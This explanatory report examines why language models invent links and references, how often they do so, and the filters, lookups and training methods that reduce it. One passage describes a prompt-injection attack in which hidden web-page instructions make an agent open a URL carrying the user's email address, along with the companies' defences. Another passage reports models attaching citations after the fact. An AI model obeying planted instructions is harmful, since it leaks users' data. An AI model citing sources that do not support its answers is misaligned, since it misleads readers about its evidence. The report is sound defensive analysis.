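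Tools built around a collection of medical literature may avoid this. In *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, reviewers could verify all 47 citations from OpenEvidence, a medical search service for doctors. DeepSeek fabricated 13 of its 39 citations and ChatGPT-4o fabricated 5 of its 33. Most of their other citations were general mentions of guidelines. Among citations to particular works, DeepSeek fabricated 13 of 19 and ChatGPT-4o fabricated 5 of 12. The test covered only one childhood condition, and a tool with a true error rate of several per cent could still produce 47 correct citations in a row.

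### Real sources that do not support the claim

In a study of medical questions by Wu and colleagues (2025), models with search avoided hallucinated addresses, while only 40–70% of the addresses from models without web access were valid, according to Rao and colleagues. But in the same study, the sources cited by GPT-4o with search did not support about 30% of its individual statements, according to *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026). Between 50% and 90% of complete responses from the seven models in the study were not fully supported. This rate is higher because a single unsupported statement means that the whole response is not fully supported.

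OpenAI's deep research agent had a similar pattern. In DRBench's own evaluation, which Rao and colleagues describe, 78% of the agent's citations supported the claims attached to them and 22% did not. About 10% of its links were dead. Even if all of those were among the failed citations, about 12% of citations would still lead to a working page that did not support the claim, compared with the 3% or 4% of links that were hallucinated. For Claude with search, 94% of citations supported their claims, so dead links alone could account for the other 6%.

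Systems from the second half of 2026 still cite pages that contradict their answers. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) collected 225 facts that had changed after the models' training ended, such as the club a footballer plays for. Using its own web search, GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, answered 93.5% of direct questions correctly. Across all types of prompt, 2.6% of its graded answers cited a page that contradicted them. When every model received the same search results, this rate ranged from 1.0% for Luna to 9.4% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. These rates exclude citations to pages that don't mention the claim, so the total rate of unsupported citations would be higher.

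One cause may be that models don't open the pages they find. With its own search, Luna answered from snippets alone in 53.6% of cases. When Walters and colleagues asked it in August 2026 whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal, it searched once, received 18 results, opened none and said that he was. Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March. Luna cited a real but outdated article on PayPal's own website. A program that checked this citation against the article might well have approved it.

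Across the seven model configurations that used the same search results, 6.4% of answers based only on snippets had a citation that contradicted them, compared with 2.3% when the model cited a page it had opened. This does not prove that opening pages prevents the error, since models may open more pages for some kinds of question than for others. Walters and colleagues therefore tested this more directly with 50 claims about athletes' clubs. Gemma 4 31B endorsed 14 outdated claims when it had to find the right page itself, but none when the page was already in the prompt. Qwen3-8B improved less, from 16 errors in 49 answers to 8.

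The remaining errors suggest that models can process the right evidence and still answer from memory. Walters and colleagues estimated which club Qwen3-8B favoured at each of its layers, the successive stages of its computation. When it answered wrongly, it initially favoured the new club in the upper layers, then switched to the old one just before the output. They did not intervene in the layers to test whether this switch caused the errors.

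Models may also answer from their weights and then attach a page that seems to match, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalisation. In an experiment with one open model and deliberately altered documents, they found it in up to 57% of citations. Van Dort and Heuss (2026) examined the internal workings of a model with retrieval and found that whether the model attached a citation was separable from whether the statement came from the cited passage. Pointers cannot correct this, because the software that inserts the address has no information about where the sentence came from.

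## How do filters catch invented links and references?

Filters can act at three points. While the model writes, software can restrict its links and references to a list of known addresses or titles. Once a draft exists, software can request each link and look up each reference. When a product displays the answer, it can remove links that no tool returned. In one experiment, a link checker helped three commercial models from 2025 cut their failing links to less than 1%, but it could not classify another 10–20% of links. OpenAI and Anthropic both document checks on the addresses their models open, but they do so to protect users' data.

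### Restricting what the model can write

When a model writes a web address, it usually gives some probability to tokens that lead to pages that don't exist. Constrained decoding removes those tokens. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations via Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes how software tests every token before each step and sets the probability of any that would break a rule to zero. The model's weights and the prompt stay the same.

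If the rule is "use only addresses on this list", a prefix tree makes the test fast, because it stores each shared beginning only once. Suppose a hospital's website has three pages, whose addresses end in "/noise/2019", "/noise/2023" and "/sleep/2021", and that each part between slashes is one token. The tree first branches into "/noise" and "/sleep". "/noise" then branches into "/2019" and "/2023", while "/sleep" leads only to "/2021". The algorithm works like this:

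1. Start at the root, where the only options are "/noise" and "/sleep". Suppose the model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, and gives the other 0.3 to tokens such as "/wards". The software sets those other tokens to zero and rescales the two options to 0.71 and 0.29.
2. Pick one, say "/noise", and move to that branch.
3. Look up the options there, "/2019" and "/2023". Suppose the model strongly favours "/2022", which does not exist, and gives the two real years only 0.06 and 0.04. The software rescales these to 0.6 and 0.4.
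4. Pick one. The branch ends here, so the address is complete and the model goes back to writing ordinary text.

The result is always one of the three real addresses. The same method works for titles, whose tokens are often parts of words. In an example from *MindRef* (2024), a model writes the title "Testamentary Capacity". After "Testament", the tree allows only "ary" or "and" as the next token.

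However, the model may pick the wrong page. In the hospital example, it favoured "/noise" mainly because it expected the non-existent "/noise/2022". If it gives "/2021" a probability of 0.9 after "/sleep", its original probabilities for the three real addresses are:

- /noise/2019: 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.03
- /noise/2023: 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02
- /sleep/2021: 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18

The sleep page has 78% of the probability that the model gave to real pages, but the step-by-step method picks it only 29% of the time. The method turns a link that would have been hallucinated into a working link to a less suitable page. *Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a way to reduce this distortion.

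*Autoregressive Entity Retrieval* (De Cao, Izacard and colleagues, 2020) describes GENRE, an early system of this kind that matches names in a text to Wikipedia articles. GENRE writes an article's title token by token, using a tree of about six million titles that takes up roughly 600 megabytes. It keeps several partial titles at once and compares their total probabilities without rescaling, which would favour the sleep page in the hospital example. De Cao and colleagues tried both versions, and the one without rescaling worked better.

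Limiting GENRE to valid titles also made its choices more accurate. On six sets of ambiguous names, it averaged 79.6 out of 100 without constraints, 85.1 when limited to Wikipedia titles and 88.8 when limited to a short list of candidates for each name. In a related test, the score fell from 88.8 to 68.5 when GENRE had to write numerical codes instead of titles. A tree of valid DOIs would probably have the same weakness, since a model could easily pick a real DOI that belongs to another paper.

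Developers can add new pages to the tree without retraining the model. De Cao and colleagues collected 50 mentions of Wikipedia articles that were newer than GENRE's training data. GENRE matched all 19 mentions that were identical to the article's title and 14 of the other 31.

A tree for the whole web would be much harder to build. At GENRE's rate of about 100 bytes per title, a billion addresses would take 100 gigabytes, and addresses are usually longer than titles. According to *Vectorizing the Trie* (2026), simple versions of the method are also too slow on the chips that run large models. A chatbot with search could avoid both problems by using a small tree of the pages it has just retrieved. Rao and colleagues call for restrictions of this kind. Having the model cite sources by number achieves much the same result.

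The software also has to detect when a link begins. For whole documents, GENRE's model copies the text and opens a bracket wherever it adds a link, and the tree applies only inside that link. A tree of three addresses forces the model to choose one even if none is relevant, so developers can add a fourth branch for "no source".

### Requesting every link in a draft

The second kind of filter checks links after the model has written them. Rao and colleagues released a free one called urlhealth, which consists of 83 lines of code. It requests an address and returns one of four verdicts, as PyPI's *urlhealth* explains:

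| Verdict | What happened |
|---|---|
| Live | The server returned code 200, "success" |
| Dead | The server returned code 404, "not found", and the Wayback Machine has a copy |
| Likely hallucinated | The server returned code 404, and the Wayback Machine has no copy |
| Unknown | The server returned any other code, or no connection was possible |

A "dead" link here means a stale one. These rules are more cautious than the ones behind the 3–13% range for search systems, under which most error codes led to an archive check. They also miss links whose whole domain is made up. Such a domain normally has no server to return a 404, so urlhealth classes the link as unknown.

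Rao and colleagues then tested the tool with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 on 435 of their expert questions. Claude and GPT-5.1 could search, check their links and replace bad ones over several rounds. Google's interface did not allow search and an outside tool in the same request, so Gemini wrote its answer first and checked the links in a separate turn.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.1 |
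|---|---|---|---|
| Non-resolving links without the tool | 4.9% | 6.1% | 16.0% |
| Non-resolving links with the tool | 0.8% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Links proposed with the tool | 7,985 | 4,203 | 4,829 |
| – live | 79.3% | 88.9% | 78.0% |
| – dead | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| – likely hallucinated | 0.4% | 0.5% | 1.8% |
| – unknown | 20.2% | 10.3% | 19.7% |
| Average number of rounds | 4.1 | 1.6 | 2.5 |

The figures for GPT-5.1 seem to contradict each other. Hallucinated links are a subset of non-resolving ones, so their share cannot be 1.8% if only 0.6% of links fail to resolve. Perhaps the second row covers the final answers, while the four verdicts cover every link the models generated, including those they later replaced. This would also explain Gemini's figures, where dead and likely hallucinated links add up to 0.7%, against 0.1% in the second row.

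This explanation does not fit Claude well, because its rate is higher in the second row (0.8%) than among all proposed links (0.5%). To produce that increase, Claude would have had to drop many working links while keeping nearly all the bad ones. The paper does not explain the discrepancy, so the exact rates after checking are uncertain. All the possible rates are still far below GPT-5.1's starting rate of 16.0%.

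The rates below 1% also leave out the unknown links. Rao and colleagues used browser software to open 600 unknown links from their main test, and 11% were dead, with some variation between models. If the same proportions apply here, another 1.4% to 2.2% of each model's links did not work. The total would still be well below the starting rate for GPT-5.1 and Gemini, but the improvement for Claude would be modest.

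The comparison may also overstate the tool's effect. The main test counted every page that GPT-5.1 had consulted, an average of 46 per question, whereas GPT-5.1 proposed only 11 links per question with urlhealth. If the starting rates also count consulted pages, part of the drop could come from the difference between the pages a model consults and the ones it cites.

The method failed with GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model. The model called the checker but kept producing links that the checker had already flagged, and 48 hallucinated links persisted through as many as 14 rounds. In its final answers, 7.5% of links were not live. Rao and colleagues conclude that a model must be good at using tools for this approach to work. A developer could also have ordinary software delete flagged links, which doesn't depend on how well the model uses tools.

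### Looking up references

A reference without a link needs a different check. A program splits the reference into fields, searches one or more sources and compares the closest record with the reference. These sources include Crossref, where publishers register DOIs along with the title, authors and other details, and OpenAlex, a free index of scholarly works. Library catalogues are better for books.

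Badalova and Mayr tested five free tools on 104 references from three documents. They had checked every reference by hand and found 33 problematic ones, including some with wrong DOIs, authors or venues and some they could not verify.

| Tool | Problematic references caught, out of 33 | Correct references flagged, out of 71 |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
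| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

RefChecker missed only one problem but flagged half of the correct references. HalRef flagged a slightly larger share of the correct references than of the problematic ones, so its warnings were useless on this sample. It is designed for papers in the format of one family of computational linguistics conferences, which may have hurt its results. The sample is also small, and 26 of the 33 problems came from a single document.

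HalluCiteChecker caught the fewest problems but is easy to run. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) report that it takes seconds on an ordinary laptop and needs no internet connection. It compares references with local copies of three databases that mainly cover computer science and physics, so it is a poor choice for a medical paper.

A language model used as the judge can still raise false alarms. According to The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences*, GPT-5.2 detected many forgeries but also flagged nearly half of the legitimate citations. CiteAudit's own checker, which divides the work between several AI agents, was 97.2% accurate. It searches the web, reads the five most relevant results and compares them with the reference character by character. The Decoder explains that it consults sources such as Google Scholar if the result is still unclear.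 Rao and colleagues note that the checker's accuracy fell to 90% on real-world cases.

Catching invented references is difficult partly because many checkers must label every reference either real or fake. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026) argues for an intermediate label for cases such as an author's nickname or a non-academic source. A person could then check the doubtful entries, so the software wouldn't have to reject them.

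### Replacing a reference with the official record

Software can also correct a reference by copying the details from a registry. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* tests this with clibib, a small program that fetches records through the reference manager Zotero, with Crossref as a fallback. When clibib is given a DOI, it returns exactly one record, and no language model writes any of the details. When it is given only a title, it has to choose the best match from several candidates.

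GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash first wrote entries for 931 papers using web search. Each model then received its own entry and clibib's record, and revised the entry field by field. The share of fully correct entries rose from 50.9% to 78.3%, and the revision made the entry worse in 0.8% of cases. When GPT-5 and Claude had to call clibib themselves while searching, the gains were smaller and the rate of new errors was 4.8%.

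The paper cites this as evidence that searching and revising should be separate steps, but the two versions also differed in how they identified each paper. In the separate revision step, software looked up each paper by the address or DOI in the benchmark's own data, whereas in the combined version the model had to find the identifier itself, as it would in real use. The benchmark's correct answers also came partly from clibib, which favours any method that copies clibib's records. The experiment shows that copying a good record works well once software has found the right paper, but it is weaker evidence of how often software will find that paper.

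The revision's success also depended on the type of error. It fully corrected 57.9% of the entries with only one or two wrong fields. Only 14 entries described a different work, and the revision fixed two of them.

The program rejects a record if its title shares too few words with the requested title. It divides the number of shared words by the number of distinct words across both titles, ignoring words such as "and" and "in", and requires a score of at least 0.3. Suppose a user wants "Noise and sleep in hospital wards" and the registry returns "Noise levels in hospital wards at night". The titles share three of six distinct words, so the wrong paper passes with a score of 0.5. The model then has to catch the mismatch, so the revision prompt includes an instruction to compare the titles again.

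### Removing links when the answer appears

The last filter works without contacting any website. As the model searches, the product keeps a list of every address its tools return. Before displaying the answer, it removes any link that isn't on the list. This would catch both addresses the model recalled from training and those it miscopied from search results.

The comparison has to ignore harmless differences, such as a final slash or a tracking code, or the filter will remove good links. The filter should also keep addresses that the user supplied. Even then, it would delete a correct link to a well-known homepage that the model produced from its training data. If the software removes a link but leaves the sentence, the claim has no source. A better product would have the model search again or drop the claim.

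### What the companies document

*Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a related check designed to prevent data theft. An attacker could hide instructions on a web page that make ChatGPT open a URL with the user's email address added at the end, then read the email address in that website's records. OpenAI therefore compares URLs with an independent index of public web pages before ChatGPT opens them automatically. If the exact URL is not in the index, ChatGPT must try another site or the user sees a warning.

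Checking only the domain would not be enough, because a trusted site can forward visitors to an untrusted one. OpenAI says in *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) that the same mechanism covers its Atlas browser and Deep Research.

An invented address is unlikely to be in such an index, so the check should often stop ChatGPT from opening one. But OpenAI does not present it as a filter for hallucinated links, and does not say how many it catches. The check applies to pages that ChatGPT opens, but a model can write a link in its answer without opening it. A new but genuine page could also trigger the warning.

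Anthropic has a simpler rule for developers who let Claude open web pages. According to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, Claude can open only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, for example in a user's message or in search results, so it cannot open one it has made up. The Japanese edition lists a separate error code for attempts to do so. Willison (2025) discussed the rule as a defence against data theft, which is also the reason Anthropic gives.

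This rule stops Claude from reading a page at an invented address, but Claude could still include the address in its answer. To catch this, the developer would have to add a display filter, which should be easy because the addresses from the search results are already available.

It is unclear whether Google, Microsoft or Perplexity removes links that its search did not return. Google's search feature gives developers a separate list of retrieved pages, but some developers still report invented addresses. One developer, mjmak, guessed in *Hallucinated URLs with grounding* that about 80% of results had at least one. mjmak had instructed the model to state its source, so the model may have written addresses into the answer instead of leaving them to Google's list. Some of the addresses reported as invented could also have been forwarding addresses that had expired.

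Willison (2023) published a leaked Perplexity prompt from December 2022 that told the model to cite search results by number. Software could then have supplied the web addresses, but it is unclear from the prompt whether Perplexity also removed any addresses the model wrote itself. The product has changed a great deal since then.

### Good sources removed, bad ones kept

Many publishers block automated visitors, so a link checker often cannot tell whether an article exists. A product that removed every link it could not confirm would lose many good academic sources. In the browser test of unknown links, 32% opened normally and 57% led to a paywall, a robot check or a similar barrier. Rao and colleagues count the second group as "not dead" because the sites were operating. But a publisher may show the same barrier for an invented address as for a real article, so some of these links could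 still be hallucinated.

Some sites respond to an invented address with a generic page and code 200, which is known as a soft 404. This causes the opposite mistake, because urlhealth classifies such links as live. The *urlcheck_smith package* has separate fields for soft 404s and for pages that seem to be checking whether the visitor is human. A checker can also request a nonsensical address on the same site. If that request succeeds too, code 200 is weak evidence that any page on the site exists.

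Lookups wrongly reject real works that the database does not list. The works most at risk are books, local government reports, older articles without DOIs, and works in languages that the main indexes cover poorly. When the clibib benchmark was being built, 9.5% of lookups found nothing, although every paper was real and came from a well-known conference or journal. Searching library catalogues would find many books, but not an unpublished report or a letter in an archive.

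The hardest errors to catch are links to a live page on another subject, like most of the DOIs that GPT-4o attached to its hallucinated references in Linardon and colleagues' test. Software could catch most of these by comparing the title on the page with the title in the reference, but that doesn't work when an answer gives a link without a title.

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) treat accessibility, relevance and factual consistency as separate tests. Suppose an answer says that noise in hospital wards shortens patients' sleep by an hour. A working link to a study of noise in schools would pass the accessibility test but fail on relevance. A working link to a study of hospital noise that never measured sleep would pass both tests but fail on factual consistency. Testing factual consistency takes longer than checking that a link opens, and it relies on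 a person's or a model's judgement.

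## Is the problem inherent to generation without retrieval?

No proof shows that a model without retrieval has to invent references, because it can always decline to give one. The proofs that hallucination is inevitable apply to base models, to models that must answer every question, or to models whose output must cover everything true. In practice, a model that avoids inventing references also gives fewer real ones, and how many it leaves out depends on how well it can distinguish the references it remembers from those it doesn't. Special training can help a model cite from memory, but in a 2025 experiment only a quarter to a third of a small model's citations were right after such training. Even perfect recall of the training data would miss newer pages and include addresses that no longer work.

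### Three different claims

People who call the problem inevitable may mean any of three things:

- A calibrated base model must get some rare facts wrong. Kalai and Vempala proved a version of this, and the bound based on the singleton rate makes it precise. It says nothing about models after post-training.
- Every closed-book model must invent references. This is false, since a model that answers every request with "I don't know" invents nothing.
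- No closed-book model can cite widely without inventing. This depends on what "widely" means. A model could in principle cite every work in its training data correctly, but it has no way to learn of a work that the data never mention.

The general arguments that hallucination is inevitable come from theory about the limits of what programs can compute and what they can learn from examples.

### A truth built to defeat the model

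Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, argue from computability theory. They treat a language model as a program that returns one text for every prompt, and assume a "ground truth", a rule that gives each prompt exactly one correct answer. They define a model as hallucinating if, at every stage of training, it gets at least one prompt wrong.

Their proof uses a method called diagonalisation. Suppose three models each answer three prompts, and the possible answers are A, B and C:

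| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | A | C | B |
| Model 2 | B | B | A |
| Model 3 | C | A | C |
| Ground truth | B | C | A |

The last row differs from model 1 on prompt 1, from model 2 on prompt 2 and from model 3 on prompt 3, so each model is wrong at least once. The same construction works for an infinite list of models, and a small change makes every model on the list wrong on infinitely many prompts. The list can also consist of the training stages of a single model, so for any model there is some ground truth that it fails to match.

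The proof constructs this ground truth to contradict the models, whereas the truth about references is what people have published, whatever a model answers. The number of works published by a given date is also finite, and a program can store any finite list. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli acknowledge that their result does not explain errors on problems within a model's computational abilities. Their examples of problems beyond those abilities are mathematical, such as listing every string of a given length or checking whether some numbers in a set add up to a target.

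They also concede that their main theorem does not apply to models that use external knowledge such as a database, because those models get information about the truth from something other than training examples. They accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, although their formal definition would count "I don't know" as an error whenever the ground truth is something else. They maintain that a model that answers any question outside its training data will hallucinate "in some formal world", but this need not be the real world.

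*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) strengthens the theorem. It proves that even when each prompt can have several acceptable answers, a single standard of truth can make every language model wrong on infinitely many prompts. But infinitely many errors can still be rare. For example, a model that fails only on prompts longer than a million words fails on infinitely many prompts, but hardly anyone will ever send one of them.

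Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, examines systems that may abstain. Some statements in arithmetic have a proof, some have a disproof and some have neither. No program that always finishes can answer "yes" to all the provable statements and "no" to all the disprovable ones, even if it may abstain on the rest. Such a program can therefore avoid wrong answers only by abstaining on some statements that do have a proof or a disproof.

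Imamura also notes that this limit disappears in simpler areas, such as arithmetic with addition only, where a program can in principle settle every statement. A finite bibliography is simpler still. But Imamura cautions that the existence of a suitable program doesn't show that a language model will behave like one.

### Valid but narrow

The other line of argument concerns learning from examples. In this theory, a "language" is any set of texts. It could be all grammatical English sentences or all real references. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, describe a game:

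1. An opponent secretly picks one language from a list of candidates, which may be infinitely long.
2. The opponent reveals the texts in that language one by one, in any order, and must eventually reveal each of them.
3. After each text, the algorithm outputs a text of its own that the opponent has not yet revealed. It gets no feedback.

The algorithm wins if, from some point on, all its outputs belong to the secret language. In the 1960s and 1970s Mark Gold and Dana Angluin studied a harder version, in which the algorithm must name the language, and found it impossible for most collections of candidates. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that the easier task of producing valid new texts is always possible.

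Their method avoids errors by narrowing what it outputs. Suppose the candidate languages are the whole numbers, the even numbers and the multiples of 4, and the opponent has revealed 4, 12 and 20, which fit all three. The number 24 is a safe output because it belongs to every candidate, but 6 would be wrong if the secret language is the multiples of 4. An algorithm that stays within the smallest candidate makes no mistakes here. However, if the secret language is the even numbers, it leaves out half of them until the opponent reveals a number such as 6. With an infinite list of candidates, the algorithm may have to keep narrowing its output forever, producing valid texts from an ever smaller share of the language.

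Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, asked whether a better algorithm could avoid this loss of breadth. In their version, the training texts are random samples from the secret language. An algorithm has breadth if, as the samples accumulate, its possible outputs come to include every unseen text in the language. They proved that, for any collection of languages that is unidentifiable in Gold and Angluin's theory, no model that writes token by token can have breadth and also avoid invalid texts. If a model's possible outputs matched the language exactly, an algorithm could use them to identify the language, which is impossible for those collections. The result still holds if the model is allowed to miss a finite number of texts, at least for models whose range of outputs eventually stops changing.

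These results support a conflict between breadth and validity, but they apply poorly to references. The theory assumes infinite languages, whereas the number of published works is finite. It also concerns texts the model has not seen, but someone who asks for a reference usually wants an accurate reference to a known work. A model that reproduced every reference in its training data would be extremely useful even if it never produced a new one. It could not reproduce references to works missing from the data, because nothing in the other references reveals their titles or DOIs.

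Kalavasis and colleagues also use a strict standard of validity, under which a model hallucinates if it has any chance of producing an invalid text. Language models normally give every token at least a tiny probability, so almost all of them would fail unless software ruled out the unlikely tokens.

Breadth and validity no longer conflict if the training data include texts from outside the language, labelled as invalid. Kalavasis and colleagues proved this for every countable collection of languages, and they take the result as evidence that feedback during post-training matters. For references, developers could check a model's output against a database and label the invented ones. But learning that one DOI is fake gives a model almost no information about others, so labels would probably do more to teach a model when to abstain than which works exist.

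Later research has measured how much breadth an algorithm must give up to avoid errors. If the target language is the even numbers, an algorithm that outputs only powers of two covers a share of them that approaches zero, while one that outputs every multiple of 10 covers a fifth. *Density Measures for Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2025) presents an algorithm that eventually makes no errors and always covers a share of the language that doesn't approach zero. Avoiding errors therefore means giving up some coverage, but not necessarily almost all of it. Researchers are still studying the limits of such coverage, as in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026).

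### A table that answers "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that all language models must hallucinate, writing that hallucinations "are inevitable only for base models." Their counterexample is a program with a calculator and a table of questions and answers. It can give answers such as the chemical symbol for gold or the sum of 3 and 8, and it responds "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI's summary says that ordinary models can also avoid hallucinating, because they can abstain when they are uncertain. It adds that no model will ever answer everything correctly, because some questions have no available answer.

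The program avoids errors by writing "I don't know" far more often than the phrase appears in its training text, so it is not calibrated in the theorem's sense. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect a well-behaved assistant to be poorly calibrated as a predictor of text.

The table is arguably a form of retrieval, since the program looks up its answers instead of generating them. The example is therefore poor evidence that a neural network could avoid errors. It still refutes the claim that errors are logically unavoidable, because a network could in principle reproduce the outputs of any finite table from its weights alone.

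Storage space is not an obvious obstacle either. At GENRE's rate of about 100 bytes per title, the titles of the 48 million papers in Galactica's training data would take up about 4.8 gigabytes. The largest Galactica model has 120 billion weights, which take up 240 gigabytes at two bytes each. That is 50 times as much space, although the weights also have to encode everything else the model has learned.

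The more important difference between a table lookup and a neural network is how they handle a missing answer. When a lookup finds no entry, it returns an empty result, which software can turn into "I don't know". A neural network computes probabilities for the next token whatever the prompt, so it must learn separately to treat a weak memory as a missing one. Networks contain signals that help with this, but the signals partly track how familiar a name is rather than whether the network has the answer. The limitation behind the objection is therefore that a closed-book model has no dependable way to detect that it lacks an answer.

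### The price of never inventing

A hypothetical example shows the possible downside of abstention. Suppose users send a model 1,000 requests, each for one reference. The model answers correctly for 98% of the 300 requests about famous works, 60% of the 300 about moderately known works, and 5% of the 400 about rare works. Every wrong answer counts as an invented reference.

| The model answers requests about | Real references | Inventions | Requests declined | Inventions as a share of answers |
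|---|---|---|---|---|
| All works | 494 | 506 | 0 | 50.6% |
| Famous and moderately known works | 474 | 126 | 400 | 21.0% |
| Famous works only | 294 | 6 | 700 | 2.0% |
| No works | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | – |

Declining requests about rare works avoids 380 invented references and loses only 20 real ones. Also declining requests about moderately known works avoids another 120 invented references but loses 180 real ones. The model then answers only 30% of requests and still invents six references.

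The calculation assumes that the model classifies each request correctly. If it declined 700 requests at random, it would still cover 30%, but about 152 of its 300 answers would be inventions. If it misclassified just 20 of the 400 rare works as famous, perhaps because it recognised the author's name, as Claude did with Karpathy, those requests would add 19 inventions at 5% recall and bring the total from 6 to 25.

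A model that could perfectly distinguish its correct references from its incorrect ones would do much better than any result in the table. It would give all 494 references it can recall, decline the other 506 requests and invent nothing. Current models are far from this. In the biomedical test, for example, declining requests did not make Claude Opus 4.8's remaining references more reliable.

### Training a model to cite from memory

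Better recall would also shift the trade-off. In the example, if the model recalled 90% of the moderately known works instead of 60%, it could answer 600 requests with 36 invented references instead of 126. Several groups have tried to improve recall by including sources in training.

Galactica was an early attempt to generate citations without retrieval. Taylor and colleagues put a title and an author's surname inside its citation markers, so a user could add the opening marker after a sentence and the model would complete it with a title. The training data contained 106 billion tokens, 83% of them from papers. Accuracy rose steadily with model size, and the distribution of the models' citations came closer to the real one. The largest model named the right paper more often than the search systems in the same tests. Taylor and colleagues nevertheless expected even larger models to need retrieval,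 because so much scientific knowledge consists of fine details.

A later comparison found the opposite order. In *Benchmark for Evaluation and Analysis of Citation Recommendation Models* (2024), each system had ten chances to name the right paper. The table shows how often it succeeded:

| Field | Galactica, 6.7 billion weights | Keyword search |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 3.3% | 19.5% |
| Computer science | 4.1% | 19.4% |
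| Medicine | 2.8% | 18.7% |
| Political science | 0.0% | 18.5% |

The gap was widest for papers with no recorded citations, at 0.3% for Galactica against 38.2% for keyword search. This Galactica model was much smaller than the one with 120 billion weights, which probably explains some of the difference. Keyword search also had the easier task, since it only had to choose from an index, while Galactica had to write out a title. Still, the result suggests that Galactica's early lead over search depended on model size and the choice of test.

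Web addresses are a different problem, because some are much easier to remember than others. In *Large Language Models are Built-in Autoregressive Search Engines*, Ziems and colleagues (2023) gave a model a few examples of questions paired with web addresses and asked it to write addresses for new questions. Nearly 90% of the documents at those addresses contained the right answer. The experiments relied on Wikipedia, where an article's address is essentially its title, so the result probably does not extend to a newspaper whose addresses end in an arbitrary number. The model's memory replaced the search engine, but the system still retrieved the pages and read them before answering.

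Source-aware training, which Khalifa and colleagues introduced in 2024, is meant to link each fact to its source in the model's weights. Developers attach an identifier to every document during a further round of pretraining, then train the model to add identifiers to its answers. *Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the early results as promising, but notes that Khalifa and colleagues tested the method only on artificial biographies in which each citation supported a single fact.

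Huang and colleagues therefore tried the idea on real documents, using titles as identifiers. They compared simple ways of attaching titles with a method they call Active Indexing, in which another model writes extra training text in two forms. Suppose a document has the title "Noise in Four Hospital Wards":

- From source to fact: a question names the document and asks about its contents, for example, "According to 'Noise in Four Hospital Wards', when was the noise loudest?"
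- From fact to source: a question requires information from several related documents, and the sample answer gives the supporting titles after each statement.

The extra text increased the training material from 390 million tokens to about seven times as much. The table shows the share of citations that were right for a model with 7 billion weights from Alibaba's Qwen family, and for GPT-4.1 without special training:

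| Documents | No training on the documents | Title after each passage | Title after each fact | Active Indexing | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 20.0% | 24.1% | 20.5% | 30.9% | 23.0% |
| Web pages | 5.9% | 8.9% | 11.2% | 29.3% | 0.0% |
| Scientific papers | 0.6% | 2.4% | 2.5% | 32.6% | 0.0% |
| New fictional documents | 0.9% | 2.4% | 2.5% | 24.4% | not tested |

Attaching a title after each fact, as Khalifa and colleagues had done, hardly helped on real papers. Active Indexing helped a great deal, but at least two-thirds of the citations were still wrong. Some of those may have been acceptable, because only one source counted as correct for the papers and the fictional documents. The comparison with GPT-4.1 is also uneven, because a language model had written some of the web pages' titles for the benchmark and GPT-4.1 could not have learned them. But on papers, GPT-4.1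 scored 93.0 out of 100 for the accuracy of its answers and 0.0 for its citations, which shows that a model can answer correctly and still fail to cite the source.

Further tests on the fictional documents suggest that a model can memorise which title belongs to a text and still fail to use that knowledge when it answers a question. When shown a whole document, the trained model named the right title 95.2% of the time. When shown only a question and its own answer, it did so 54.2% of the time. Simply repeating the documents more often in training raised accuracy on whole documents from 27.0% to 74.6%, but lowered accuracy on questions and answers from 7.8% to 6.0%.

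The number of documents may also matter. When the model had to learn only the fictional documents, which had 6,822 titles, 46.7% of citations were right, compared with 24.4% when it had to learn all four collections. The amount of extra training text may have differed too, so this is weak evidence about what would happen with millions of documents. However, accuracy was still rising when the extra text reached 16 times the size of the original documents, and larger models did better.

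Constrained decoding limited the Qwen models' citations to a list of known titles, so none of the models could invent one. The method is not purely closed-book, because the list has to exist outside the weights, but the model never reads the documents when it answers.

Huang and colleagues see memory as a supplement to search. Citing from memory worked better than citing from search only when the search results were poor, and combining the two usually worked best. Citing from memory also takes less computation, since the comparable search method needed about 130 times as many input tokens per question. *ATTRICITE* (2026) describes a more recent model that relies on a search tool to find citations. Reinforcement learning raised the rate at which the model found the right paper by 10.4 percentage points, in tests designed to include papers it had not seen.

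### Pages too new and links that have died

A model can't have learned about a page that did not exist when its developers collected the training data. Further training can add new documents, as the experiment with fictional ones shows, but there will always be a gap between the last update and the user's question. If someone asks for the current guideline on noise in hospitals, the model may give an accurate but outdated reference to the 2023 edition, without any sign that a 2025 edition has replaced it.

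A model that declined all questions about recent work would not invent references to it, but it would answer fewer questions. Without retrieval, a model can still sometimes give a correct link to a recent document if the address is predictable. For example, if the addresses of a ministry's annual reports differ only in the year, the model can guess the next one and may be right, but it cannot confirm that the ministry has published the report.

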